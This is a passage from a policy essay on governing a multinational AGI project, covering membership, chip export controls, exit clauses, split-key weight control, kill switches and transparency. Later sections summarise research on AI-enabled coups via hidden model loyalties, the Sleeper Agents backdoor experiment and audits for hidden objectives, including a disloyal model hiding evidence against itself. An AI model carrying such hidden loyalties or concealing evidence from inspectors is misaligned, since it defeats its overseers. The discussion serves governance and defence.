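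The break hurt both sides. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Around 90 could stay because they found posts elsewhere in Europe or in the United States. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments, along with 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment and other contributions. Staff also spent many months passing on what their Russian colleagues knew. Some physicists opposed the decision because they thought scientific contacts helped preserve peace, while others wanted CERN to go further.

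Critics complained that CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute has 16 member countries, but Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. CERN let existing work with the institute continue but ruled out new projects.

An AI laboratory could not wait 33 months to cut off a hostile partner. It would also lose more than CERN, which publishes its results, because researchers returning home from an AI project would take unpublished training methods with them. These risks support a probation period. Some countries spend two to five years as associates before becoming full members of CERN, and an AI project could use a similar period to watch how a newcomer handled less sensitive work.

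### Enforcing exclusion through chips

An excluded country may still be able to rent the computers it needs. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips were able to use them remotely, in other countries' data centres. The US government tried to prevent this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to prevent the use of remote access to get around existing restrictions.

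According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

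The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. On the assumptions used earlier, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. MacAskill's threshold is nearly 400 times higher. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work across several sites. Because the rule depends on a company's ultimate parent, it also closes the kind of gap that the Dubna institute left at CERN.

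The rule is less than three weeks old, so nobody knows how well it will work. It depends on what exporters know about their customers, who can hide who owns them. But it is good evidence that a government with power over the chip supply can try to enforce a country's exclusion far outside its own borders. A coalition that included the Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment would have more power over that supply.

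Exclusion can also spread to countries that have broken no agreement. The United States now requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because it fears that they may be diverted to others. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggested as a neutral host, therefore needs American permission for many of the chips such a facility would use.

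The United States did all this alone and will accept public comments until January, after the rule has taken effect. In a joint project, it could use the same powers against a country that the other members considered in good standing. The rule also depends mainly on where a company is based, so a Chinese company that behaves well is still restricted unless it gets a licence. Good standing is supposed to reward restraint, but it can't do so if a member may cut off a well-behaved country anyway.

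Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would make the reward more dependable. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. A joint project could adopt a similar rule and require its members to license chips to every certified country.

### Fairer admission and expulsion

Published criteria would help applicants see what they must do, and would embarrass members that refused applicants for other reasons. CERN has used such criteria since it opened membership to countries outside Europe in 2010. But someone still has to apply the criteria. For example, according to an IAEA document, the agency's rules reserve some board seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology, "including the production of source materials", and let the outgoing board choose them. The world's largest producer of uranium, which is a source material,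 still did not get one of these seats.

An AI project could have its inspectors judge whether a country met the technical conditions, such as the security of its data centres and its record on large training runs. Members could then reject a qualified applicant only by a supermajority, and they would have to publish their reasons. Expelling a member should also require a supermajority of both the votes and the founders, not counting the accused country.

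The draft treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. It mentions only "enforcement", which a majority could interpret as it liked. The treaty should list the offences that justify expulsion and specify whether attacking a non-member is one of them. It should also separate urgent security measures from permanent penalties. If a member appears to be stealing the model, the project has to cut off that member's access immediately, but it can hold a proper hearing before deciding what happens to the member's equity and votes.

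An independent tribunal should conduct that hearing. CERN's treaty sends disputes between members to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method, but rejected applicants can't use that process. The AI project's tribunal would also have to hear applicants and non-members, because a country that never joined might still lose its AI services if accused of secret training. The project and the accused country could each choose one judge, and the president of the International Court could choose a third. The judges would need security clearances to see the intelligence, and a deadline of perhaps 60 days.

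A tribunal could not force the United States to supply chips to anyone. But if the tribunal cleared Brazil, Dutch and Japanese companies would have a treaty right to keep supplying Brazil, and their governments would have a legal reason to resist American pressure to stop.

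## Withdrawal rights and control of the model

A member that loses a vote, or a case before such a tribunal, may decide to leave. The right to leave protects a small country against abuse. If the others use the AI in ways it opposes or restrict its access, it can take its money and researchers elsewhere, and they may treat it better to keep it from leaving. But the same right would let the United States leave once the project had built AGI, taking half the data centres, much of the staff and perhaps the model.

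Governments often use exit rights to reassure weaker partners. In *Insuring the Weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) studied the founding treaties of organisations created between 1945 and 2005 and found that vetoes and exit rights act as substitutes. A country that can block decisions has less need for the right to leave. Founders were more likely to include such protections when power among them was more unequal, according to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*. In an earlier draft of their paper, Daßler and colleagues found that exit clauses were more common in organisations with weighted or majority voting than in those that require unanimity.

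MacAskill's proposed coalition would have weighted votes and one member far stronger than the rest. Organisations like this usually have an exit clause, but the draft treaty that Forethought published does not. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country normally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The omission would probably bind New Zealand more tightly than the United States, which could more easily ignore legal objections to its leaving.

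The draft paper includes a simple model of how an exit right protects weak members. Suppose joining the project is worth 10 units to the allies, and the United States then pushes through changes that benefit itself but reduce the allies' gain by x. If the allies can leave, they will do so once x exceeds 10, so the United States has to keep x to 10 or less if it wants them to stay. Without an exit right, nothing limits x.

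This protection would be weaker for AI. The United States could still take nearly all of the 10 units before the allies had reason to leave. Life outside the project might also become much worse after AGI. If exclusion then left the allies 20 units worse off, they would accept losses of up to 30 units before leaving. Their threat to leave would become less effective as they lost the rest of their bargaining power.

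### How existing treaties handle exit

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, is fairly easy to leave. The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* quotes the exit clause, Article X, which lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events.

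In March 1993, after questions arose about whether it was secretly producing plutonium, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. It later expelled the international inspectors, who left on 31 December 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* explains that North Korea argued it had already served the rest of its notice period in 1993.

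The Security Council did nothing when North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *NPT Withdrawal*, by Bunn and Rhinelander, argues that the Council could legally have delayed or even forbidden the withdrawal. The American and Soviet negotiators based the treaty's withdrawal clause on one in the 1963 test-ban treaty, but added duties to notify the Council and give reasons so that it could act. China, which has a veto, opposed even an order that North Korea keep to the treaty while the Council considered its case. A review of withdrawals from an AI project would be equally useless if the departing country or its closest ally could block the result, as the United States could under MacAskill's voting rules.

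France and Germany later proposed stricter terms. Under the French proposal, a country that left would remain responsible for earlier violations, and the Security Council could make it return nuclear materials and equipment it had received as a member. Germany wanted everything a country had gained through membership, including know-how, to stay under inspection forever. Germany also wanted to bar countries from leaving while they were breaking the treaty.

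Bunn and Rhinelander doubt how much North Korea would have had to give up under the French plan. Soviet help had begun before the country joined the treaty, its main reactor copied a published British design, and the uranium probably came from its own mines. An AI project would have the same difficulty recovering the training methods that departing researchers had learned.

The two big research projects make exit slower and more expensive. The agreement behind the fusion reactor ITER, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), lets members give notice of withdrawal only after it has been in force for ten years. A member that leaves still has to pay its share of the construction. If the reactor is already operating, the member must also help pay to dismantle it.

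The ITER agreement gives this right to withdraw to any party "other than the Host Party", which is Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community. The reactor is in France, and the other members would have had little reason to spend billions on it if Europe could leave and keep the site. Euratom is bound until the agreement ends, after an initial 35 years or earlier if every party consents.

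| Treaty | When a member can give notice | How long the notice lasts | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | At any time | Three months | The exit clause sets no further duties |
| ITER | After ten years; never for the host | One to two years | Construction costs, dismantling costs if the reactor is operating, and earlier obligations |
| CERN | After seven years | One to two years | Any minimum period it accepted for a particular programme |
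| MacAskill's draft | No exit clause | No exit clause | No exit clause |

A country that withdraws from ITER or CERN must wait until the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so a country that gives notice in January waits almost twice as long as one that does so in December. Two countries have left CERN. Yugoslavia left in 1961, as soon as the seven years were up, and Spain left in 1968 (CERN library listing, 2012). Spain rejoined in 1983.

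### How often countries leave

Countries rarely withdraw from international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. Governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of the countries that leave later return.

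Most threats to withdraw are a form of bargaining. In 2018, President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. He obtained lower costs for the United States and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. Members of an AI project should expect the same tactic, and the other members would find a U.S. threat much harder to resist if most of the project's engineers worked in California.

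Countries are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from other members' or when their power is declining. A declining country has a reason to threaten to leave now, because it will have less influence later, while a rising country can wait. If AGI would strengthen the United States and weaken everyone else, the risk of allies leaving is therefore highest shortly before AGI. The United States could stay until afterwards and then demand new terms.

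In January 2026, the US government announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. The withdrawal is smaller than it sounds, because only a handful of these are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to. Some of the others, such as the UN University, don't have countries as members. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, and its exit from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, takes effect on 31 December. This will be its third exit from UNESCO, which it rejoined in 2003 and 2023.

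The United States is staying in the World Bank, where it has the most votes, and in the United Nations, where it has a veto. This supports MacAskill's decision to offer it a majority, since it tends to stay where it has power. But it has left organisations under more than one president. *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation, and finds that they were not confined to unilateralist leaders or to periods of American decline.

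Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that an organisation usually survives when a member leaves, although losing a founder makes collapse more likely. When a powerful country leaves, others may follow. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years.

All these figures come from organisations that had little of value for a departing member to take. Leaving UNESCO does not make a country more powerful than the members that stay. North Korea is a better guide to the worst case, because it left a treaty when it wanted to do what the treaty prohibited. The statistics suggest that routine quarrels rarely end in withdrawal, but they can't show what a government would do if AGI were within its reach.

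### What an AI exit clause has to settle

Before anyone leaves, the members need to decide what happens to the model weights, because they can't reliably take back a copy. Belfield's allied project might give each country its own copy, which would respond faster than remote access, but every country that left would already have the model. A treaty could require a departing country to delete its copy, and inspectors could watch the deletion, but they couldn't prove that the country had no other copies. This makes remote access much safer.

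Intellectual property is nearly as difficult. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data, according to Forethought. Under ITER's agreement, a country that leaves keeps the rights it acquired earlier. Both rules are fair to countries that paid for the research, but in an AI project they would let a country pay for one year of membership, learn the best training methods and start a rival project. Members could receive finished products immediately and the most sensitive methods only after several years. Former members could keep a licence for medical or scientific tools but lose the right to use the training methods.

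Data centres on a departing country's territory are a more immediate problem. CERN's treaty makes the country that hosts its headquarters responsible for winding up the organisation, and ITER will eventually hand its facilities to France to dismantle. An AI project should instead own the chips, erase all model weights from them before the host gets the building back, and have the right to move the chips to another member. The host could buy the empty building.

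A country that withdrew would also need to accept continuing duties. It could promise not to train any model above the compute threshold without permission for five years, to admit inspectors, and to keep the project's secrets. The members could hold its equity in a separate account and release it in yearly instalments as long as the country complied. That might persuade Germany to comply, but it would do little to restrain the United States if it already had the finished model.

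A long notice period could also let a departing country read the project's research for two more years. Its access to new models and methods should therefore end on the day it gives notice, but its financial and security obligations should last much longer.

However, every penalty for leaving makes the right to withdraw less useful to the small countries it is meant to protect. If New Zealand had to give up access, lock away its equity and accept five years of inspections, its threat to leave would not be credible. The treaty could solve part of this problem by making the penalty depend on why a country leaves. A country could leave without penalty if an independent tribunal found that the others had broken the treaty, but would face the full restrictions if it left for its own advantage. ITER's special rule for the host should also apply, so that a country with a large share of the data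 centres could leave only with the consent of most of the other founders.

### Six keys out of nine

A treaty can forbid the United States from leaving with the model but can't physically stop it from doing so. MacAskill therefore proposes split-key control, "if technically feasible", in which each of the nine founders would hold one part of the encrypted weights. Unlocking the weights would take six founders, so any four could prevent it.

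The mathematics is simple and dates from 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to share a secret among several people. In one version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one other point on the line. Any two people can use their points to draw the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

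To require six people, the project would use a curve instead of a line:

y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The secret key is a₀. Six points determine the whole curve, while five leave a₀ completely open. (Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so that partial information doesn't narrow the possibilities.)

Split keys are far safer than separate copies. Suppose that each of the nine founders has a 10% chance of having what it holds stolen, and that these risks are independent. If every founder has a full copy of the model, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If each founder instead has one part of the key and a thief needs six parts, the chance that enough parts are stolen is about 0.006%.

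The United States would have much more power through its votes than through its key. It would have 52% of the equity but only one of the nine keys, and under MacAskill's rule six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without it. The United States might ask for a rule that its key is always required. Its allies should resist this, because if the United States seized the data centres on its territory, they could respond only by unlocking the weights themselves. Even without such a rule, if Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all refused to act against their intelligence partner, the remaining four founders would be too few to unlock the weights.

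The members would also have to replace the keys whenever a founder left. If they didn't, four departures would leave five working keys, too few to unlock the model. New keys would restore the two-thirds rule, but two-thirds of eight founders still rounds up to six, so three founders could block access instead of four.

The bigger limitation of split keys is that a locked model can't run. To use it, somebody has to unlock the weights on computers, half of which would be in the United States. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chips that encrypt a model during training and release it only with a key that several parties might control. It describes this as a way to delay or control deployment and acknowledges that it doesn't prevent misuse inside the project. Split keys are therefore most useful before a model goes into service, when the founders could use them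 to stop anyone from starting it early. After that, the founders would need other ways to control the computers.

One option is to run the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that its operator can't look into, so that the weights stay sealed even while the model is running. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of this by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. The enclave kept the weights secret from the institute and the questions secret from Anthropic, and the test took less than two hours once everything was in place. This is encouraging evidence that a government and a company can share control of a model. But the partners still had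 to scale the method up to the largest models, and the trial didn't test the enclave against a partner trying to seize the computer.

Allies could also control training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews proposals for chips that would start a large training run only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. Allies could then block the training of a dangerous model, which MacAskill's voting rules don't let them do. The review warns that high standards of physical security could take several years to reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that full control built into the chips is not yet available for most hardware. A project that began next year could split its keys immediately, but it would have to run its models on chips not designed to resist tampering by their host.

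### Who can switch it off?

Under MacAskill's proposal, the leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to the kill switches, but he doesn't say whether one leader could use them alone.

If any one founder could shut the project down alone, wrongful shutdowns would be common. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 5% chance per year of shutting it down wrongly, because of a false alarm, a domestic crisis or a quarrel over money. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37% a year.

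Requiring more countries to agree reduces this risk but also makes a real seizure harder to stop. The last column below assumes that the United States has taken over the project and that each of the other eight founders has a 60% chance of acting in time.

| Founders who must agree | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 99.9% |
| Two | 7% | 99% |
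| Three | 0.8% | 95% |
| Four | 0.06% | 83% |

Requiring two or three founders to agree to a shutdown looks like the best choice. These probabilities are invented, and the founders' mistakes would not be independent, since one piece of false intelligence could mislead several governments at once. Their willingness to act would not be independent either. If Washington threatened the first country that tried to shut the model down, the others might also hold back. Even so, requiring two founders instead of one removes most of the accidental shutdowns and reduces protection very little.

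A shutdown should also be easy to reverse. For example, any two founders could be allowed to stop the project for 48 hours, after which it would restart unless four voted to keep it off. Easy reversal matters most when the model is used for collective defence. If the members' power grids depended on the model to keep out hostile AI, even a short shutdown could be dangerous, and an attacker would have a strong reason to trick two governments into ordering one.

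The same dependence would make leaders reluctant to use the switch at all. A shutdown in the project's first year might inconvenience some researchers, but ten years later it might close the hospitals of the country that ordered it.

A safer kind of switch stops the computers unless somebody tells them to continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one version, in which each AI chip carries a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. Bostrom's plan for regular signed messages from several countries works similarly. The allies would only have to stop renewing the licences, rather than send a command into data centres that foreign soldiers had surrounded.

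The length of the licence determines how long anyone who seized the chips could use them. A one-day licence would give the United States a day at most, if the chips worked as designed. A three-month licence would give it enough time to do almost anything it wanted. Short licences make accidental stoppages more likely, so the project would need several independent ways of sending renewals.

### Half the computers in one country

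MacAskill would divide the project's computing power equally between the United States and the other founders, which follows the logic of the 1946 plan to spread nuclear plants. If the other founders stayed united and could unlock the model, they would have as many of the project's chips as the United States.

The other member countries would have fewer chips overall, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity. A US government that seized an unlocked model could also run it in private data centres. Limiting the American share of the project's own chips is therefore a weak protection by itself. It matters more that the model never runs only in America. The treaty could require the project to deliver an encrypted copy of each new model to data centres in at least two other countries before anyone unlocks it. If the host then seized the newest model, its opponents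 could run the same one.

The allies could also ask for legal protection for the computers. ITER's property has immunity in every member's territory, and CERN has special agreements with its host states. Soldiers can ignore immunity, but it would stop a local court or tax office from taking the computers and make a seizure an obvious breach of the treaty.

Some of ITER's other terms would be dangerous to copy. The organisation must obey French rules on safety, licensing and protection against malicious acts, which is sensible for a nuclear site. In an AI project, a similar term could give the American government, as host, a lawful reason to enter a data centre, halt a training run or remove foreign staff. ITER's agreement also doesn't oblige any member to transfer technology against its own export-control laws. Under the same clause, the United States could refuse to send the allies a model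 that an American contractor had trained without breaking the treaty. An AI agreement should list the host's powers narrowly and exempt transfers between the project's sites from export controls.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the United States tested the limits of its power over an AI developer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and the company refused to drop the two prohibitions.

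The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. At a meeting on 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

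Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude inside military systems, but it no longer disputed that the company had no access to the model once Claude was in those systems. A week later, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

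The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

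The government did not seize Anthropic, and the company kept its models, its other customers and its right to sue. The case is therefore weak evidence that the United States would send soldiers into a data centre, but better evidence of how much a host country can do without them. The ban on business with defence contractors, which the California court rejected, would have covered cloud companies that also work for the military. If a joint project chose an American developer that the president disliked, a similar order could deprive the project of computers, regardless of what two-thirds of the members had decided.

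Anthropic limited military use of Claude only through its contracts. It had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Allies who relied on a treaty clause against misuse would be in the same position, which is a good argument for locks that work without the host's cooperation.

But the appeal ruling suggests that an American court might treat such locks as a threat. The judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that a company might alter its own model. Under MacAskill's plan, eight foreign governments would hold keys and switches designed to stop the model from working if the United States misused it. A future defence secretary could call that a supply-chain risk with much more justification than Hegseth had.

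The courts were also slow. The California ruling came six months after the designation, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict". Courts might be more sympathetic to eight allied governments than to one company, especially if the United States had promised them these powers in a treaty, but the governments could not count on a decision before a captured AGI made it irrelevant.

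The allies could reduce the legal risk by asking Congress to approve the locks before the first training run. A statute could allow foreign founders to withhold their keys, specify that doing so under the treaty is not sabotage, and exempt the project from the supply-chain laws and the Defense Production Act. Congress could repeal the statute later, but it would have to debate the change in public, and the allies could stop renewing the chip licences before it voted.

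## Transparency and checks on insiders

The founders can use their votes, keys and switches sensibly only if they know what the project is doing. For example, a government won't refuse to renew a chip licence over a plot it doesn't know about. Citizens and countries outside the project would know even less than the founders, and would have to trust the project's leaders about almost everything.

Secrecy can keep even powerful politicians uninformed. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated American war spending, asked about an enormous unexplained plant in Washington state. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. The plant made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Truman received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

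Complete openness would be dangerous too, since criminals could run published weights or learn from a detailed account of how a model broke into a bank. But most of the information outsiders need to judge the project would be of little use to criminals, so openness and security conflict less than they first seem to.

### Who should see what

Petropoulos and colleagues make openness the default in their European laboratory, with exceptions only for security. Managers need information to fix problems early, member countries need it to see whether the laboratory is on course, and the public needs it to check that the member countries are keeping to their original goals. Researchers who hid information without a clear security reason could lose their programme.

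Several of the proposed tools come from Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The laboratory would protect whistleblowers, publish safety assessments, and disclose its models' capabilities and the goals it had set for them. These disclosures would also cover models still in training, because a project could use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

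Petropoulos and colleagues would also aim audits at big strategic decisions, because many public bodies can account for every small expense but can't explain why they started a programme. This is sensible for research budgets, but small details matter a great deal for security. A single unexplained login to the computers that hold the weights could be the start of a theft. Automatic records could capture such details without giving researchers more paperwork.

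If a transparency rule allows secrecy for clear security reasons, it is hard to decide which reasons qualify. If the project's director decides, the director could use the exception to hide anything embarrassing. An independent inspector could review each decision to keep something secret, and secrecy could expire after a year unless the inspector renewed it.

The project could divide its information like this:

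| Information | Public | Member governments | Cleared inspectors | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model spec | Full text and every change | Drafts and the reasons for changes | Also the training data, to check that the model follows the spec | Full text |
| Test results | Main results and known dangers | Full results, without instructions for causing harm | Everything, and the right to run their own tests | Results relevant to their work |
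| Incident reports | A summary by a fixed deadline | Immediate notice | Immediate notice and the original computer records | Lessons from every incident |
| Use of the strongest models | Totals for each member and purpose | Who used them and for what | Full records | Records of their own team's use |
| Security details | Whether the project passed its last audit | Serious weaknesses and repair deadlines | Everything at the sites they inspect | Only what their job requires |
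| Model weights | No access | Part of the key, for founders | Supervised tests, without taking a copy | A few people, never working alone |

Inspectors would see more of the project than the governments that own it, because any of those governments might want to seize it, and each has its own spies and leaks. A small international team of inspectors would also be easier to vet than nine government bureaucracies. The inspectors would have to promise not to pass secrets to their own countries, and some would probably be pressured to break that promise.

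The model spec should be the easiest document to publish, since it doesn't explain how to build the model. Publishing it might help a few users find ways around its rules. But if part of the spec were secret, nobody outside the project could tell whether that part included instructions to favour the director or the host state.

### How insiders could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse. If AI could do their jobs, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

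Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance falls to about 5%.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen:

- Loyalty to leaders: the head of a government or an AI project replaces human staff with AI systems that obey that person, even when the orders are illegal.
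- Hidden loyalties: somebody trains a model to look neutral while secretly serving them. If the model then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, until armies and governments are using disloyal systems.
- Exclusive access: a few people are the only ones able to use the strongest AI, and get its help with weapons, hacking, persuasion and planning while everyone else relies on weaker models.

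In a joint project, the director, a few engineers at the contracted company, or officials from one founding country could try any of these or combine them. A director with exclusive access to AI that does research could ask it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, and no human engineer would need to know.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, and protect this training against their own senior staff as well as outsiders. They also propose that developers audit models for hidden loyalties, publish their model specs, share information about what their systems can do and how they use them, and give several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities. Under their proposals, governments would forbid officials to use public AI systems for partisan purposes and would buy military AI from more than one supplier. Davidson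 and colleagues would avoid a single centralised project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks, and would protect any such project against coups from the start.

Some of these checks would suit a joint project well. Its founders are obvious independent groups to share access with, and each would notice if the director cut off its access to the best model. But if the project had a monopoly, armies would have only one AI supplier.

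Training a model to refuse to help with a coup is harder than it sounds, because the model has to recognise the coup. Plotters could divide their plan into tasks that look harmless, such as drafting an emergency decree or updating the access list for a data centre. A model that refused too readily might also block the duty team during a real attack. The model spec should therefore define who has authority over the project. For example, the model could refuse to extend emergency powers without signed approval from six of the nine founders, which is easier to check than whether someone's motives are legitimate.

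### Checking whom a model serves

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would limit the model spec to prevent the AI from being loyal "to any single country or any single person". A model loyal to a company, a political party or two countries acting together would still comply with this wording, so it would be safer to require that the model serve only the project's lawful procedures.

More seriously, the draft includes no independent check that the finished model follows the rule. The members would vote on a document, and a contractor would then train the model. The contractor's engineers could follow the document, make an honest mistake or add a loyalty of their own choosing, and the model might give the same answers in a demonstration in all three cases.

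Researchers have already built models that behave this way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Searching for prompts that triggered it and training the model not to respond to them sometimes made the model better at hiding it. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, as a conspirator would, so the experiment doesn't show that such loyalties arise by accident.

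A later experiment was more encouraging. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers. That is about all an ordinary customer can do, and about all a founder without technical access could do in MacAskill's project.

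The teams knew they were looking for something, and nobody had designed the goal to defeat their methods. A conspirator with months to prepare could hide a goal better. Inspectors should therefore follow the whole process as well as examine the result. They could keep a sealed record of all the training data and every change to the model, then compare it with the contractor's account. They could also retrain parts of the model themselves to see whether they get the same behaviour.

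Inspectors would also need AI to search so much material. They shouldn't rely on the project's latest model, because a disloyal model could fail to report evidence against itself. They could use an older model or one from another developer, but under a complete monopoly like MAGIC, only weaker models would be available.

The best time for this inspection is before anyone can run the model freely. The founders could refuse to unlock the weights until inspectors from at least three countries had approved the model. The split keys would then enforce the loyalty rule, which otherwise depends on the contractor's honesty.

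### Why international organisations are hard to hold to account

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) defines accountability as people's right to set standards for an organisation, judge whether it has met them and punish it if it hasn't. Transparency helps people judge the organisation, but it achieves little if nobody has the power to punish.

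Grant and Keohane ask who should have the right to hold an organisation to account. One answer is the people who gave it power, and another is the people its decisions affect. The World Bank answers to the governments that fund it, but villagers living beside one of its dams may have no say. A joint AI project would have the same problem on a larger scale. Its founders might be content with a model that made them rich but put millions of people in other countries out of work.

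Grant and Keohane's "Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics" (2005) lists seven ways to hold power to account: orders from superiors, supervision by other institutions, control of funding, legal action, markets, criticism from peers and damage to reputation. A successful AI monopoly would weaken several of these at once. It would have no competitors for customers to turn to and no peers who understood its work. Members could threaten to cut its budget at first, but this threat would lose its force once the project earned a large income of its own. Accountability would then depend more on supervision and legal action, and both are difficult in international organisations.

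Long chains of delegation weaken supervision. Citizens elect a parliament, which supports a government, which sends a representative to the project's board. The board appoints a director, who hires a contractor, whose engineers train the model. If an engineer in California ignores a warning and the model then damages hospitals in Germany, German voters can punish the German government, which had no authority over the engineer and may have voted against the release.

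Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that international bureaucracies have power beyond what governments intend to give them, partly because of their expertise and because they decide how to classify things. In an AI project, the staff would decide which tests count as evidence of safety and which events count as incidents, and they would draft the options the board votes on. If the only options were to release a model in May or in June, the board would have lost most of its control over the release.

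Barnett and Finnemore also describe how an organisation can slowly get used to breaking its own rules. Staff make one exception under pressure, nothing terrible happens, and the exception becomes normal. Without anyone planning it, an AI project might skip one safety test to meet a deadline, then skip it for each later model because the first model caused no harm. Outside inspectors are useful because they haven't grown used to the exceptions.

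### Cholera in Haiti

Legal action against international organisations often fails because they have immunity from national courts. This immunity protects their independence, but it can leave the people they harm with no way to seek redress.

In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti near a base of United Nations peacekeepers from Nepal. Sewage from the base had contaminated a river that people used for drinking water. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims asked the UN for compensation in 2011. In 2013, the UN told them it could not receive their claims because doing so would require a review of political and policy matters.

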